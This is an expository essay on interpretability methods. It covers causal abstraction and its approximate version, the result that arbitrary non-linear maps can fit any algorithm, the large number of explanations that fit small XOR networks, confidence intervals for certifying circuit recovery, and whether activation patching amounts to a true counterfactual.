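Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler description is true of a network. The description is a causal model, called the high-level model, with its own variables and functions. The researcher specifies how to translate states of the network into values of the high-level variables, and interventions on the network into interventions on those variables. The description is exact if intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the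 high-level model. In the most common version, each high-level variable has its own group of neurons, the groups do not overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.

One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

Y1 = max(0, x1 − x2), Y2 = max(0, x2 − x1), Y3 = x1 + x2

Z = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)/2

One description of this network gives the right output for every input but makes wrong predictions when we intervene on the neurons. According to this description, Y1 and Y2 together record which number is larger, and the network then outputs that number. For the input (5, 3), the three neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and Z is 5. If we copy Y1 and Y2 from a run on (3, 5) into this run, the description predicts an output of 3, because the second number should now count as the larger one, but the network still outputs (0 + 2 + 8)/2 = 5. If we copy the two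 neurons from a run on (9, 1) instead, the description predicts 5 and the network outputs 8.

The network uses only the sum of Y1 and Y2, which is the distance D between the two numbers. A high-level model with Z = (x1 + x2 + D)/2 predicts both results correctly. Geiger and colleagues also present the version with a yes-or-no comparison as an exact abstraction, but these swaps show that it holds only for interventions on the inputs.

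Descriptions seldom fit trained networks exactly, so the theory also has an approximate version. The researcher chooses a measure of how far the description's answer is from the network's, a distribution over interventions, and a summary statistic such as the average. The accuracy that researchers report for DAS is one such summary.

A good score still doesn't establish what to call a variable. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label depends on the examples used to choose it. If the honest answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, the same direction fits "honesty" and "formality" equally well, and only examples where the two differ can show which label is better.

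### A map that fits any algorithm

The translation from activations to variables can also do too much of the work. DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if researchers may use any invertible function of a layer's activations, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

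- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper shows that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to output all their tokens in practice.

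The conditions also suggest why the result holds. Because every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough function can identify the input, compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables, and store these values in separate coordinates. When an experimenter swaps one coordinate between two runs, the new combination of values may be one that no input produces. The function can still map it to an activation that gives the predicted answer, because the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The function then carries out most of the algorithm, while the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and its outputs reachable.

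The paper's experiments show that researchers can find such functions in practice. One experiment tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet when the map was a neural network, swaps gave the predicted answer every time in models of every size with random weights. The fit was worse for the two smallest models after full training. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's and came close to perfect only when training was complete.

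Flexible maps can also remove evidence about where a network stores something. In a small network that judges whether (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), linear maps fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which suggested that the separate comparisons were easiest to find in the early layers. With a non-linear map, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers. However, an algorithm that stores x1 unchanged stayed at about 50% under every map. The paper attributes this to the map having too little capacity, so a map that exists in theory may still be hard to learn.

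One way to avoid the problem raised by the theorem is to allow only linear maps. But this assumes that networks store the relevant concepts linearly, and the paper cites evidence that they do not always do so. A linear search will miss any concept that is stored nonlinearly.

Testing the map on new kinds of input seems a better answer, because it does not require assuming how the network stores information. In a further IOI experiment, the learned map failed on prompts containing names absent from the training prompts, as one would expect if it had memorised facts about particular names. New prompts with familiar names had not exposed the problem, so it matters what researchers hold back for testing. As with DAS, they can also repeat the search on a network with random weights for comparison.

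The paper compares the problem to an older dispute over how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself, while a weak one may miss information that the network uses. Interventions were supposed to settle what the network uses, but the same trade-off applies when they use a learned map.

### How many explanations pass the same tests

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough that they could check very large numbers of candidate explanations.

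The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. These two methods have different intermediate steps, so it should be possible to tell which one the network uses.

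Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates, keeping those consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and trying to match each one's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. This time they tested each match by swapping activations, as in causal abstraction. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm. The interventions therefore did not determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons carry it out.

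Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

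Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, so Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. That part alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because a circuit and the same circuit with one superfluous neuron count as two. The circuit test also does not check whether the removed parts matter in the full network, so a test of completeness would probably rule out many of the 85. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed the kind of intervention test that researchers use as evidence for an algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

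More interventions could settle some of these disagreements. In the network with y = 2A + B, the weights 3 and 0 fitted the ordinary runs as well as the true weights, 2 and 1, did, but setting A to 0 ruled them out. If two explanations of the XOR network predict different outputs under some intervention, a researcher can run it and reject at least one of them. But if they predict the same output under every intervention, no experiment on the network can separate them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same observations.

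Whether the remaining choice matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that does this well. But claiming that a circuit is *the* mechanism also requires ruling out the other explanations, which very few studies of language models have tried to do.

### From tested prompts to new ones

Measurements that are exact for every tested prompt are still only a sample of what the network does. Asiaee's intervals cover other prompts from the same distribution, but they have to be wider if the researcher has not fixed the number of tests in advance. The simplest version of these wider intervals divides the permitted chance of error, δ, among all the points at which the researcher might stop. The share for test n is

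δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, and the interval after n tests is the sample mean plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)). At 95% confidence, the margin is ±0.070 after 2,000 tests. Fixing the number of tests in advance would give ±0.030, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

Asiaee's second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate mean m, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The method therefore rejects every m for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars, and the remaining values form the interval. In an experiment with IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, the interval was about ±0.005 after 2,000 tests.

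That experiment measured how much of the logit difference returned when a circuit's heads took their clean values in a corrupted run. The number of tests needed to certify an average recovery with 95% confidence was:

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify at least 0.90 | Tests to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

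Each test takes three runs (clean, corrupted and patched), so even the table entry with the most tests requires fewer than 5,000 runs. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how far the true average lies above the threshold. With the simpler intervals, certifying the 13 heads at a threshold of 0.90 took 1,875 tests, and the formula gives about 25,000 for 0.95.

A circuit can average 0.95 recovery and still fail completely on one prompt in twenty. Rarer failures take more tests to rule out. If a circuit passes 300 tests without failing, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than 1% of prompts. Asiaee also caps recovery at 1, so a circuit that overshoots the full network's logit difference counts as perfect, even though it may omit parts that work against the answer.

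Researchers can find failures faster by testing the interventions they suspect most. This alone would bias the average, so Asiaee mixes in ordinary interventions and gives less weight to results from interventions the search selects more often than usual. The weighted average still estimates the original quantity. But searching for failures is an inefficient way to certify that something works. For one simplified image classifier, certifying a score of 0.90 took 131 tests, compared with 64 using ordinary sampling.

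The same classifier shows how much a certified score depends on the interventions it covers. Asiaee removed half of the units in one layer of the classifier, which recognises handwritten digits, and then swapped random units between runs in both the full and the reduced network. The two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the first could overestimate how well the reduced network matches the original.

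Testing a network on prompts from one distribution, however many times, doesn't guarantee the same results on prompts from another. Pearl and Bareinboim's work on external validity addresses the same problem in experiments on people, where an effect measured in one population may not hold in another. A researcher studying a network can rerun the experiment once the new prompts are available, but has to assume that the mechanism will stay the same for prompts that don't exist yet, such as the jailbreaks people will write next year. Joshi and colleagues cite several cases where such assumptions failed, including edits to a model's knowledge that no longer worked when someone paraphrased the question.

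### Can anyone verify a counterfactual about a model?

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, to describe what interventions can show. They put activation patching on the second rung because it shows how a change affects outputs on average over a set of prompts. They put claims about what the model would have done on one particular prompt on the third rung, and consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which roughly means data in which someone has varied the relevant concepts in a known way.

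Yet, as Asiaee notes, a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output, so it seems one can check such a claim by rerunning the prompt with the activation changed.

Joshi and colleagues explain in an appendix why they think this is not enough. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have written if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: using what happened to infer the background factors in this case, making the change, and working out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, because the other two require a structural causal model and "not merely the ability to intervene".

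For a patient, this objection would be right, because doctors know neither all the background factors nor the equations. A network is a fully specified model, in which the background factor is the prompt and the equations are the layers. Running the same prompt with the new activation therefore performs all three steps. (If the software drew the original answer at random from the model's probabilities, the researcher also needs to reuse the same random numbers.)

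Joshi and colleagues do not apply the distinction consistently. Another appendix, which gives their rules for classifying methods, lists patching a single prompt under the counterfactual rung, alongside proofs that a mechanism is unique. The main text leaves open when patching coincides with a counterfactual. For a stated activation, a stated replacement and a known prompt, it always does. On raw activations, then, the two positions do conflict, and Joshi and colleagues are wrong.

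A causal claim is much stronger when it concerns concepts. Suppose a model has two activations, A and B, which are both 1 for harmful requests and 0 for all others, and it refuses whenever 2A + B is above 1.5. It refuses a harmful request because the sum is 3. To claim that the concept of harm caused the refusal, we would need to know whether the model would have refused if it had not represented the request as harmful.

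| Change to the run | 2A + B | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 | 1 | Complies |
| Set B to 0 | 2 | Refuses |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | Complies |

Every row gives an exact counterfactual about activations. But the question has no definite answer until someone decides whether the model's representation of harm is A, B or both. A mistake in that decision would not show up in any of the runs.

Controlled supervision can help with such decisions. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts in which some concepts differ and others stay the same. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers each varied concept separately, apart from its order and scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Even perfect labels would not settle the example above, since A and B both match the label on every request. Interventions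 can show that A has twice the effect of B, but not which of the two should have the name.

Joshi and colleagues also examined how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that a reader could take to be stronger than the method supports. Typically, researchers patched some activations and then described "the circuit", or trained a probe and then wrote that the model "encodes" something. The figure is rough because the language models agreed only moderately with each other and the rules treated hedged claims, such as "may encode", as unhedged. When Joshi and colleagues excluded claims that were suspect only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0%. If these claims are wrong, the error in most of them is in the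 step from a measured effect to a concept or a unique mechanism, since the researchers could have checked what the network would have done on a given prompt by running it.
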